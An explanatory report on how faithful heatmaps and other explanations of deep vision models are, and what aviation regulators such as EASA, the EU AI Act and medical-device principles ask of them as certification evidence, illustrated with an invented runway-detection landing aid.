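# Explanations of deep vision models as evidence for certification, and how faithful they can be

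## What certification requires and what an explanation of a vision model is

Deep vision models are neural networks that judge what images show, such as where a runway lies, whether a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, or whether a scan contains a tumour. A wrong judgement can kill someone, so a company often needs formal approval, called certification, before it can put such a system into service. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as written assurance from a third party that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. An assessor examines the evidence, and an authority or another independent body decides whether to grant certification.

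In this field, an explanation is any account, meant for a person, of why a model gave an output or how it works in general. The best-known kind is the heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of the image that supposedly mattered. Researchers became interested in explanations as evidence for certification because a trained network lacks the written path from requirements to code that conventional certified software has.

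### From requirement to code to test

Civil aviation has a demanding and well-documented certification process. *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics* (Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong et al., 2020) explains that engineers first ask what happens if a function fails. If the failure could cause a crash, they must show that its probability is below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If it could injure or kill some passengers without causing a crash, the limit is 10⁻⁷. The severity of the failure also determines the software's assurance level, from A (most critical) to E, which sets how much evidence the developer must provide.

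The usual standard for the software itself is DO-178C. Developers derive high-level requirements from the needs of the system, refine them into low-level requirements and an architecture, write source code, and compile it. At each step they document links in both directions. For example, a requirement for a landing gear warning might be "warn the crew if the aircraft is below 800 feet with the gear up". One line of code compares the altitude with 800, another checks the gear, and a test feeds in 790 feet with the gear up and expects a warning. Every requirement links to code and a test, and any line of code that can't be justified by a requirement shouldn't be in the program.

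Coverage measures then show whether the tests exercised all of the software. At the highest level, developers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, so the gear warning needs a test where only the altitude differs and another where only the gear position differs. The manufacturer presents this evidence to the authority, which grants the certificate. Strictly, aviation engineers "qualify" a piece of software and certify the aircraft. ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for industrial electronics also tie the required rigour to the risk.

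### What training does to this chain

Suppose a company builds a landing aid in which a camera in the aircraft's nose feeds a network that outlines the runway on the pilot's display. The product is invented, but *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses the same problem to show where the standards fail. Nobody can write down every way a runway can look through every sensor in every kind of weather. So the engineers collect images, perhaps millions, mark the runway in each, and let a training procedure adjust the network's weights (its internal numbers) until the outlines are right.

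An assessor can trace the resulting program's short source code to requirements such as "multiply these two matrices". But everything specific to runways is in the weights, and no weight corresponds to "detect the runway". Boniol and colleagues point out that if the same network also detects other aircraft, it is hard to determine which part does which job.

Coverage fails too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can give 100% coverage. A coverage report exposes untested branches in the gear warning, but it doesn't expose any gaps in the testing of the runway network.

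Once engineers freeze the landing aid's weights, the same image gives the same outline, up to rounding on some hardware. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for this system. Randomness is therefore a less serious obstacle to certification than people often suppose. However, the engineers can't derive the outline from a rule that somebody wrote.

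The network can also fail without a software bug or a hardware fault, for example because an image is overexposed. Boniol and colleagues call such cases "algorithm associated hazards", which require the safety analysis to broaden its older definition of failure, which covered faulty hardware and code.

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by the engineering standards organisation SAE International, starts from the position that existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. SAE is working with EUROCAE on an additional standard that covers the machine-learning part of a system and leaves DO-178C unchanged for conventional software. Their 2025 progress report, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

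One alternative, the "Overarching Properties", gives up on traceability. A group including the European and American aviation authorities developed these properties, which require an applicant to show that the intended behaviour is correctly defined, that the system implements it, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. Boniol and colleagues think this approach suits computer vision. Tambon and colleagues are less enthusiastic, noting that the properties come without a checklist and that few seemed to have adopted them by 2021. An explanation could still help with the third property. A runway network may well have learned things that nobody asked for, and someone has to find out what they are before anyone can argue that they are harmless.

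Vidot and colleagues therefore treat explainability as a new requirement that machine learning creates. Ordinary software doesn't need it, because the requirements already explain each line of code. But explainability is weaker than the traceability it replaces, because a heatmap concerns one image, while the trace from the gear requirement to its code holds for every flight.

They also list four people who might want an explanation, and in the runway case each wants something different. The developer wants to know why the outline jumped to a motorway on one rainy test flight, and which training images would fix it. The assessor wants grounds for believing that the network will work throughout its operational design domain, meaning the weather, lighting and types of runway the company designed it for. The pilot wants to know, within seconds, whether to trust the current outline. The accident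 investigator, working later from the recorded image, wants to know what caused one particular error.

### The families of explanation

Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the outline in a single frame, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. Explanations also differ in when they enter the design. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation on a model not designed to provide one.

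Most of the methods below are attributions. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be the image, with one entry per pixel or region, and let $f(x)$ be the network's score for "runway". An attribution assigns each entry $x_i$ a number $\phi_i$ for its contribution to $f(x)$. However, "contribution" has no single meaning. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that each method defines it through its own choices, such as how the image would look without a region, and that a heatmap means little until the reader knows those choices.

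A gradient heatmap, the simplest method, shows the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ for every pixel, which takes one backward pass through the network to compute. The map is speckled, and brightest where a tiny change in a pixel would change the score most. This sensitivity can differ from the pixel's importance. If the score has already levelled off near its maximum, the derivative may be close to zero even for the pixels that raised it to that level.

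**Grad-CAM** works on a late layer of the network, which represents the image as a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some learned pattern. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to each grid, averages it over the grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids, and discards negative values. The software then stretches the result, a grid of roughly 7 × 7 cells, over the whole image, so the reader sees smooth blobs. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell spans 32 pixels, which could easily include both the start of a distant runway and the lights in front of it.

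**Integrated Gradients.** Here the user picks a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, and the method adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. They form a pixel-level map that is usually less patchy than the plain gradient. The map depends heavily on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero, so an unlit runway surface at night could never show up on the map, however heavily the network used it.

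**SHAP and LIME.** Both usually cut an image into segments and ask how the score changes as segments come and go. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's score when only the segments in the set $S$ are present. A segment's attribution is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the segments could arrive:

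$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ segments. Fifty segments already have about $10^{15}$ subsets, so in practice the software samples. LIME also switches segments off at random, then fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily; the coefficients are the attributions. (With one particular weighting, this regression recovers the Shapley values.) The reader sees segments shaded for or against "runway". Neither method can avoid deciding what replaces a missing segment. Grey paint, a blur and a patch from another photograph can all give different answers.

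**Occlusion and random masking.** Occlusion slides a grey square across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. RISE, a random-masking method, hides random sets of regions in many copies of the image and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which it was visible. Both methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, and both again produce a heatmap. Vidot and colleagues describe a related method that searches for the smallest area whose blurring stops the network from recognizing the object. Hiding regions can also test other heatmaps, though this has its own difficulties.

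**Concept-based explanations** answer questions in human vocabulary, such as "do approach lights matter to this network?" In the best-known version, TCAV, an engineer gathers images with and without approach lights, records the activity of an internal layer on each, and fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction across that boundary represents the concept. The engineer then computes the share of runway images for which a small step in that direction would raise the runway score. The reader sees a result, such as "positive for 85% of runway images", only for the concepts the engineer thought to test.

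**Prototype networks** have the explanation built in. During training they store a set of prototypes, typically patches from training images, and they score a new image by how closely its parts resemble those patches. The explanation shows each part of the image beside the patch it resembled, such as part of a known runway. Unlike a post-hoc heatmap, this comparison is a step in the network's computation. But the network compares its internal representations of the patches, so two patches it scores as nearly identical may look unrelated to a person.

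**Visualisation of internal units.** A researcher picks one unit in the network and finds the images that activate it most strongly, or generates an artificial image that does. An older technique projects a layer's activity back into pixels. The results show what a unit responds to, such as parallel white stripes, but not how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

Two other kinds of explanation don't fit neatly into this list. A counterfactual explanation shows a small, meaningful change to the image that would change the output. For example, it might show the same approach with the lights off, for which the network outputs no outline. Influence methods estimate which training images contributed to the network's answer.

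In this list, the heatmap methods and counterfactuals are local, while concept scores and pictures of units are about the model as a whole. Prototypes are partly local and partly global. Papers don't use these terms consistently. Vidot and colleagues classify SHAP as global, whereas Sarpong and Commey treat it as local. The formula above takes one image, so "local" seems right, though people often average SHAP scores over a dataset and call the result global.

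### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other. Zablocki (2025) warns in *Explaining vision-based driving models* that heatmaps are easy to compute but not always faithful.

Many runways have approach lights, rows of lamps that lead up to the near end. Suppose that nearly every runway in the landing aid's training images had them switched on. The network could then learn to find the lamps and draw an outline just beyond them, and it would score very well on test images from the same airports. The lamps would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops doing so in use. The network would draw no outline at a small airfield without approach lights, and it might draw one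 over a road with evenly spaced lamps.

A heatmap can highlight the runway, as an assessor would expect, even when the network relies on the runway's lamps. The explanation method may respond mostly to strong edges, which are plentiful on runways, or its coarse grid may spread the lamps' signal onto the tarmac. To check what the network relies on, someone could paint out the lamps in the image and leave the runway, then paint out the runway and leave the lamps. If the network's outline of the runway disappears in the first case and survives in the second, the network relies on the lamps.

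A faithful heatmap of the same network would highlight the lamps. It would look less sensible, and a hurried reader might blame the heatmap software. So choosing the method whose heatmaps look most sensible is a bad idea in the cases that matter, because it favours methods that hide shortcuts.

It helps to ask what the assessor has learned from the glowing runway. Let $H$ be the event that the heatmap falls on the runway. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

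$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{network uses the runway})}{P(H \mid \text{network uses the lamps})}$$

If the method would highlight the runway in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the heatmap should not change the assessor's opinion. Estimating the denominator requires networks that are known to use the lamps, so heatmaps of ordinary networks are not enough.

### Three uses of an explanation

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what someone wants to use it for. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explainability for developers and auditors from explainability for pilots and other end users. Grouping developers with auditors seems a mistake when the purpose is to weigh evidence.

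A developer hunting for faults can use a fairly unreliable explanation, because she only uses it to decide where to look. If a heatmap highlights the approach lights, she can edit them out of two hundred images and count how many outlines the model loses. If the heatmap was misleading, she has lost an afternoon. The greater risk is that she stops looking after a run of heatmaps that show no faults.

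A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An explanation can serve as evidence for one of its claims, such as that the network locates runways from the runway itself throughout the operational design domain. A hundred heatmaps that highlight the runway support that claim only if the images represent the domain and the method would have exposed a network that relied on something else. Heatmaps don't measure how often the landing aid fails, so they can't show that it meets a requirement like the one in an example from Boniol and colleagues, where a vision component in an automatic taxiing system has to keep undetected errors below 10⁻⁴ per flight hour.

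The operator's case is different because a pilot on final approach can't run a follow-up experiment. Although Boniol and colleagues note that explainability "is not a usual objective in certification", they recommend it partly to reassure the user, because a user who misreads the system may act wrongly. But if the outline is wrong, a convincing heatmap could falsely reassure the pilot and make them slower to look out of the window. Vidot and colleagues cite the principle that a system should withhold its explanation when the input is outside the conditions it was designed for. The heatmap methods above have no such check, so they will produce heatmaps even for inputs outside those conditions.

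## What regulators and standards ask of explanations

Aviation has the most detailed requirements for explanations, set out in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of a "concept paper", from March 2024. Much of what EASA asks for under the name of explainability is a check of whether an image lies within the conditions that a network's designers planned for, which heatmap methods don't provide. The paper isn't law. EASA presents it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, that companies can use to prepare an application and that EASA can refer to in individual certification projects.

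EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. "Development and post-ops" explainability serves accident investigators, among others, while "operational" explainability serves pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers as they work.

### What engineers, authorities and investigators need

Learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model, comes before any explanation. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report from a joint project of EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes these activities as a W-shaped process. The report's running example is a camera system that spots other aircraft. Engineers derive requirements for the data, then collect and label images that meet them. They train a model and evaluate it on images not used in training. Next they convert the model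 to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion can change its performance. An independent check then confirms that the data matched the requirements and that the engineers used it correctly.

EASA calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence that this process gives. That seems right, because if all the landing aid's images came from three airports, even perfectly faithful heatmaps would only describe how it behaves at those airports. So a company can't offer heatmaps to make up for limited data or poor test results.

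But EASA also expects explanations to support learning assurance, because it accepts that the W-shaped process may leave the inner design of a complex network too opaque. This need not be circular, since testing can establish how often the network is right, and explanations can then help engineers look for problems that the test images didn't expose. How much they would find was an open question when the CoDANN II project began, and Cima and colleagues set out to identify which gaps in learning assurance, "if any", the techniques could fill.

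The first three of EASA's nine objectives in this area deal with explanations in the ordinary sense. EXP-01 requires the applicant to list everyone, apart from end users, who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life, with their role and expected expertise. For the landing aid, the list might include a test engineer who trains networks every day and an accident investigator who has never trained one. EXP-02 requires the applicant to determine what each person on the list needs. EASA's suggestions for meeting this objective, which it calls "anticipated means of compliance", are that explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect bias left in the model, and support the absence of unintended behaviours.

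The last of these goals is very ambitious because even many reassuring heatmaps can't establish that a model has no unintended behaviours, although a single heatmap can help engineers find one.

EXP-03 then requires the applicant to identify and document methods that satisfy these needs. For the network as a whole, EASA mentions pictures of its filters, generated images, and the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. For single outputs it mentions local approximation (the idea behind LIME), pictures of activations, and saliency maps, which are heatmaps by another name. It calls this list illustrative and expects research to produce better techniques. (EASA also treats "post hoc" as a synonym for "local", which is confusing. TCAV, for instance, is a post-hoc method that describes the model in general.)

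Suppose the landing aid's developer tries five heatmap methods, picks the one that shows the neatest runways, and documents the choice. Assessors could disagree about whether this meets EXP-03. One might accept the documentation as it stands. Another could object that the method has to satisfy the needs identified under EXP-02, and reasonably ask how the developer knows that this heatmap would have exposed a bias. EASA doesn't specify a test that would answer that question.

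### Monitors and recorders

The next five objectives concern confidence and monitoring, and have little to do with heatmaps. EXP-04 requires the system to indicate its confidence in its output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. EXP-05 requires it to monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, EXP-06 whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits, and EXP-07 whether its confidence stays high enough. EXP-08 adds the results of this monitoring to the data that the aircraft records.

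The input, output and confidence monitors can detect problems, but none of them gives a reason for the network's answer. The numbers in the following examples are invented. During an approach in mist, the input monitor might estimate visibility at 900 metres, below the design domain's minimum of 1,500, and raise a warning. In clear weather, the output monitor might catch an outline that jumps sideways by half a runway's width between two frames. The confidence monitor might withhold an outline that the network scores at 0.6 when the minimum is 0.9.

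EXP-05 covers both the range of the inputs and their distribution. Low sun and wet tarmac may each be within the domain, yet the training set may contain almost no images with both. A monitor that checks each parameter separately would let such an image through. Monitoring range and distribution depends on a good description of the domain. EASA requires developers to define the domain but gives them no further guidance on how, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a tabular language for the definitions.

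These monitors could catch a network that finds runways by their approach lights only if the engineers had thought of the lights. If "approach lights on or off" is a parameter of the domain, the input monitor can flag an unlit airfield as rare or unfamiliar, but otherwise it may not flag it. The confidence score may not help either, since the network could assign high confidence to a lamp-lined road that it mistakes for a runway. An explanation could draw attention to the lights before anyone had thought to list them, which the monitors can't do.

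EXP-09 concerns recording. Airlines need data to check that crews use the system safely, and the manufacturer needs it to notice, for example, that the images in service have drifted from the training images. Accident investigators need enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and determine whether communication between the crew and the system broke down. EASA suggests that the recorded data could include images of what a user did at their workstation. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash, and somebody has to supply the tools that make its contents readable to people.

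For the landing aid, the most valuable item to record would be the images. With those and the frozen weights, an investigator could rerun the network and apply any explanation method, including one developed after the accident. Recording is probably the most robust of the nine objectives because it doesn't commit anyone to a method that may turn out to be unfaithful.

Six of the nine objectives are about confidence, monitoring or recording. The balance is similar when an approved system changes. If the company wants approval for another airport, EASA expects the people who need explanations and their needs to stay the same, but EXP-03 to EXP-09 apply again. If it only moves the network to new hardware, the monitoring and recording objectives apply again but EXP-03 doesn't. That exemption is a little surprising, because engineers often compress a network to fit new hardware, and EASA wants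 explanations to help detect bias in the deployed version as well as the trained one.

### What pilots and controllers need

EASA assumes that explainability for end users must be broken down into attributes before anyone can assess it in practice. It proposes understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

Understandability (EXP-11) means that the explanation is clear and unambiguous to someone in the middle of a task. Relevance (EXP-12) is more demanding, because the user has to be able to judge from the explanation whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA lists six kinds of information that might help:

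- the goal of the action
- the assumptions and context behind the training
- the system's usual way of reasoning, including the weight it gave each factor
- the elements of the situation that it took into account
- any trade-offs it made, such as cost against risk
- the sources of its data

Most of these could go into a manual or a fixed message without anyone looking inside the network, because a designer knows which camera supplies the images and what the outline is for. Only the reasoning and the elements taken into account depend on what the network computed for each image, and a heatmap might help explain these. But a heatmap that would highlight the runway whether the outline was right or wrong wouldn't help the pilot judge the outline, and it would be irrelevant by EASA's definition.

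The level of abstraction (EXP-13 and EXP-14) is the amount of detail in an explanation. A novice may want more detail than an expert, and anyone under time pressure wants less. EASA also says that a user who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation. This is true of people, but it is a poor basis for design, because users who trust a system too much most need to hear about its weaknesses.

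Timeliness (EXP-15 and EXP-16) covers when the user gets an explanation and whether they can ask for more. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the landing gear, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation and no benefit from one. It relies partly on "latent explainability", the knowledge from training that pilots use to work out why the system did something. On that view, a heatmap beside the runway outline during the last seconds of an approach would only distract the pilots.

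Validity is the closest of the five attributes to faithfulness. Under EXP-17, the applicant is to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's task. EXP-17 sets no threshold and has no suggested means of compliance. The other four attributes do have suggested means of compliance, and the one for level of abstraction fills most of a page.

It isn't even clear what a valid explanation would have to match. The landing aid might display "runway identified from threshold markings", meaning the white stripes at the near end. If the markings are in the image but the network used the lamps, the message is accurate about the runway but wrong about how the network identified it. A developer who checked explanations only against photographs of runways could still call it valid.

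EASA treats explanations as one of many influences on trust, and notes that a warning about a malfunction won't make a user trust the system more. But it also mentions explanations given after a decision in order to "reinforce trust", and a plausible heatmap could do that without being faithful.

How much explanation the user needs depends mainly on how work and authority are divided between person and machine. EASA anticipates the following needs at each level:

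| Level | Example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Visual traffic detection in the cockpit | Nothing beyond what existing systems provide |
| 1B, assistance | An assistant that proposes the best diversion | Enough to make a decision that still takes human judgement |
| 2A, cooperation | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Feedback on decisions and actions, at a level of detail the user can absorb |
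| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a shared goal |
| 3A, more autonomous | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override the system when necessary |
| 3B, fully autonomous | A flight with no human user | Nothing, as there is no user |

EASA requires no new explanation mechanism for the Level 1A example, which is a vision system. It argues that the existing rules for designing flight decks to prevent and contain crew errors are enough, because the system changes neither the pilot's task nor how the pilot interacts with the equipment. The invented landing aid only draws an outline for the pilot to look at, so it would probably be Level 1A too.

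This is reasonable for the display itself, but less so for its errors. Pilots learn roughly when a conventional traffic display is likely to miss something, but a network might miss a white aircraft against a particular kind of cloud for reasons not covered in any manual. EASA expects the development objectives to apply at every level, so the input and confidence monitors would have to handle such cases. For the simplest vision systems, then, engineers and authorities would look at the heatmaps, and pilots might never see one.

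### From concept paper to regulation

Explainability used to be more prominent in EASA's framework, as one of four "building blocks" alongside trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance and safety risk mitigation. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* describes this four-block version. (The CAA, Britain's aviation authority, considers the existing specifications for small aircraft inadequate for such systems.) Issue 02 no longer has a separate block for explainability. It puts explanations for engineers under AI assurance, next to learning assurance, and explanations for pilots under human factors.

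EASA is now turning this material into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and call for a general framework and then adaptations for each area of aviation. EASA published the general part on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the NPA sets standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it is limited to Levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, still lists explainability among the key elements.

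Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show the topic of users' interaction with AI moving from the ethics objectives to explainability, while overreliance moves to human factors. Separating overreliance from explainability may prove awkward, since a convincing explanation could cause overreliance.

The rules are still some way from final. Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026, and on 10 September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second NPA, which will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation, was also still to come.

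EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or there may be no user. If nobody is in the cockpit, only the people who build, approve and investigate the system will read its explanations, and they have time to check whether an explanation is faithful.

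In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants. The questions about assurance cover data, performance, generalisation and robustness. Explanations come up only once, alongside alerts and training, in the questions about the human role. EASA's research project on approval methods also concentrated on generalisation, data and robustness. Together, the paper and the project suggest that EASA sees explanations mainly as something users need, and relies on other evidence to decide whether a network works.

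### The AI Act, medical devices and cars

The EASA proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 108 applies these requirements through the EU's basic aviation regulation, so the maker of the landing aid would meet them by following EASA's rules. The Act applies more directly to other high-risk systems.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that the individuals who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The article mentions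 interpretation tools as a possible aid but doesn't prescribe any particular tool, and a provider could argue that good instructions and a confidence score are enough.

Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when they are significantly affected by a deployer's decision based on certain high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. If a border authority turned a traveller away after a face-recognition match, the traveller would want to know how much weight the officers gave the match and whether anyone checked it. Even a faithful heatmap over the traveller's face would provide little of this information.

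The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply yet. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in areas such as biometrics and border management, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by the EU's sectoral laws.

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* in 2024, a set of guiding principles without legal force. The principles define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. A tumour detector could therefore count as transparent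 without heatmaps, provided that doctors know which patients it was tested on and how often it misses a tumour. The intended audience includes patients and hospital administrators as well as clinicians.

For cars, the relevant standards are ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault because a function isn't good enough for the situation, and the newer ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. For example, a pedestrian detector that relies on the kerb could work as built and still miss a child in a car park, which is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. If an explanation highlighted the kerb, engineers would know to test the detector in places without one.

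### Who has to understand, and how well

EASA's guidance includes all four readers that Vidot and colleagues identified (developer, assessor, pilot and investigator). It adds controllers, maintenance engineers and the airline's safety staff, who look for trends in recorded data. The AI Act adds deployers, overseers and people affected by decisions, and the medical principles add patients. Most of these people need to know what the system is for, when it fails and what to do about it. Only the developer, the assessor and the investigator clearly need to know what the network computed.

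Under EXP-01 and EXP-02, the applicant describes the authority's expertise and decides what explanations the authority needs, and the authority then judges the result. An applicant with a weak system therefore has little reason to decide that the authority needs a method that could expose the weakness.

A threshold for faithfulness would limit that freedom, but Issue 02, Articles 13, 14 and 86, and the medical principles don't set one. Aviation sets numerical limits elsewhere, such as the one on catastrophic failures per flight hour. A comparable rule for explanations might require the developer to train several networks known to rely on approach lights, and to show that the chosen method highlights the lights in at least 95% of their images. The 95% figure is invented, and choosing a real one would be hard, not least because certification experts doubt that explainability can be measured.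 Without such a rule, an applicant can meet the wording of EXP-17 by asserting that its explanations are valid, and each assessor decides how much proof to demand.

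## What certification experts say and what written safety cases contain

Specialists in AI certification mostly expect explanations to play a modest part in it. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 of them between January and March 2024 for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. XAI, or explainable AI, is the research field that produces heatmaps and similar methods. The researchers found the specialists through their own professional networks. All 15 came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there permanently, and each had current projects or publications on certification, explainability or both.

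### Two camps

One group expected explanations to have little influence on certification. Some thought other measures, such as minimum scores on performance tests, would be enough. Others believed that explanations of a complex system can't be robust or comprehensive enough, or that they become too intricate to be useful. One interviewee with a background in neuroscience compared XAI to the way people justify snap decisions afterwards, when the justification may sound sensible but not be the real motive. This interviewee thought only the network's complete calculation could count as a true explanation.

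The other group included many who had used explanations successfully, for example to find errors in an image-processing system. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds defects should be part of it. But they too saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a network has some property), and they wanted human inspectors to stay involved.

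The two groups' views are closer than they sound. Fresz and colleagues summarise how much impact on certification each interviewee expected: low for three, low to medium for three, medium for eight, medium to high for one, and high for none. All five interviewees who actively research explanation methods expected at least a medium impact, while six of the other ten expected less. The five may know better what the methods can do, or they may favour their own field, and fifteen interviews are too few to tell which.

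Almost all the interviewees agreed that explainability isn't truly measurable and won't become so, or that measuring it would at least take user studies. Yet they also wanted clear requirements for certification, such as specific metrics. The car standard ISO 21448 raises the same difficulty. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing whether a network bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts, and such an analysis can become a pass/fail criterion, though someone then has to define what counts as a pass.

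User studies can measure whether a pilot understands a heatmap, but not whether the heatmap is faithful, because the pilot doesn't know what the network computed either. Researchers have scores for faithfulness, but the scores often disagree with one another.

According to the interviews, people often choose a method because it is easy to run and gives accessible results. SHAP is common because it is open source and convenient, although the interviewees knew the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability. So a certification file could easily contain a SHAP heatmap just because the software was free. Some projects failed because the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations, or because the experts had no time to look at them.

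Fresz and colleagues think that more interviews would have added little, because the main opinions had converged. That is plausible for the range of arguments, but not for how common each opinion is. People from the same networks may well have read the same papers, and opinions in a sample from French or American aviation could be distributed differently. The impact ratings are also rough, because the published list of questions doesn't include a request for a rating, so the researchers probably inferred the ratings from what people said.

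More fundamentally, the interviews record what people expect of explanations without testing whether those expectations hold. The accounts of how certification works today deserve more weight, because many interviewees know this from their jobs.

### The problem of incorrect evidence

Two of the interviewees with the most certification expertise pointed out that assessors check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the relevant standard, but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct.

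For conventional software this usually works. The assessor of the landing gear warning checks that every requirement has a test and that the test report contains what the standard asks for. She assumes that someone really ran those tests on that software, and the assumption fails only if somebody lied or made a serious mistake. (The interviewees' claim may be too sweeping, since some authorities watch tests themselves. But watching an engineer run heatmap software would only confirm that the software produced the heatmap.)

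The landing aid's developer could run well-known software correctly on the right network, report the output honestly, and still give the assessor a wrong heatmap, such as one that highlights the runway when the network uses the lamps. A developer can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

Fresz and colleagues ask who would be responsible for the correctness of such evidence. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee it with current methods. Assessors who have to examine how each explanation was produced need deep knowledge of XAI, which few have had reason to acquire. The aviation standard DO-178C is a possible model. If a tool replaces a check and nobody verifies the tool's output, the developer must first show that the tool works. An authority could treat heatmap software the same way, but it would need an agreed test for the software.

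Another interviewee named two assumptions behind conventional testing that are unreliable for trained networks. The "uniformity hypothesis" is that one test can stand for a whole class of similar inputs, so if the gear warning works at 790 feet, it almost certainly works at 780. The "competent programmer hypothesis" is that software written by a competent person doesn't fail in completely unpredictable ways. Neither assumption is safe for the runway network, which might find the runway in one image and miss it in another that looks almost the same to a person.

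This suggests that helping to plan tests is a better reason to want explanations than general reassurance. If an assessor knew from an explanation that the network relied on the white threshold markings, she could group the test images by the state of the markings (fresh, worn, wet, under snow) and ask for enough images in each group. She would then know which images count as similar, which would restore part of the uniformity hypothesis. But if the explanation were unfaithful, she would group the images by the wrong feature, and the test results would look more general than they are.

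*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper by engineers and researchers from organisations including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway company SNCF. It states that explanations can serve two purposes in certification, giving the authority confidence and helping the end user operate the system. However, it reports that concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct were "still lacking".

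The white paper suggests filling the gap either by attaching a measure of confidence to each explanation or by reconstructing a causal model of the network's behaviour. Delseny and colleagues acknowledge that if engineers had a complete enough causal model, they could use it instead of the network. The paper lists the extent to which certification needs explainability at all as an open question.

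They also say that after a catastrophic failure, investigators would need to know the root cause and the scope of the problem. Suppose the landing aid fails to detect a runway in the rain. The airline has to know whether the problem affects every wet runway or only those with new asphalt. A heatmap of that one image might suggest a cause, but it can't establish the scope.

### Explanation as structural inspection

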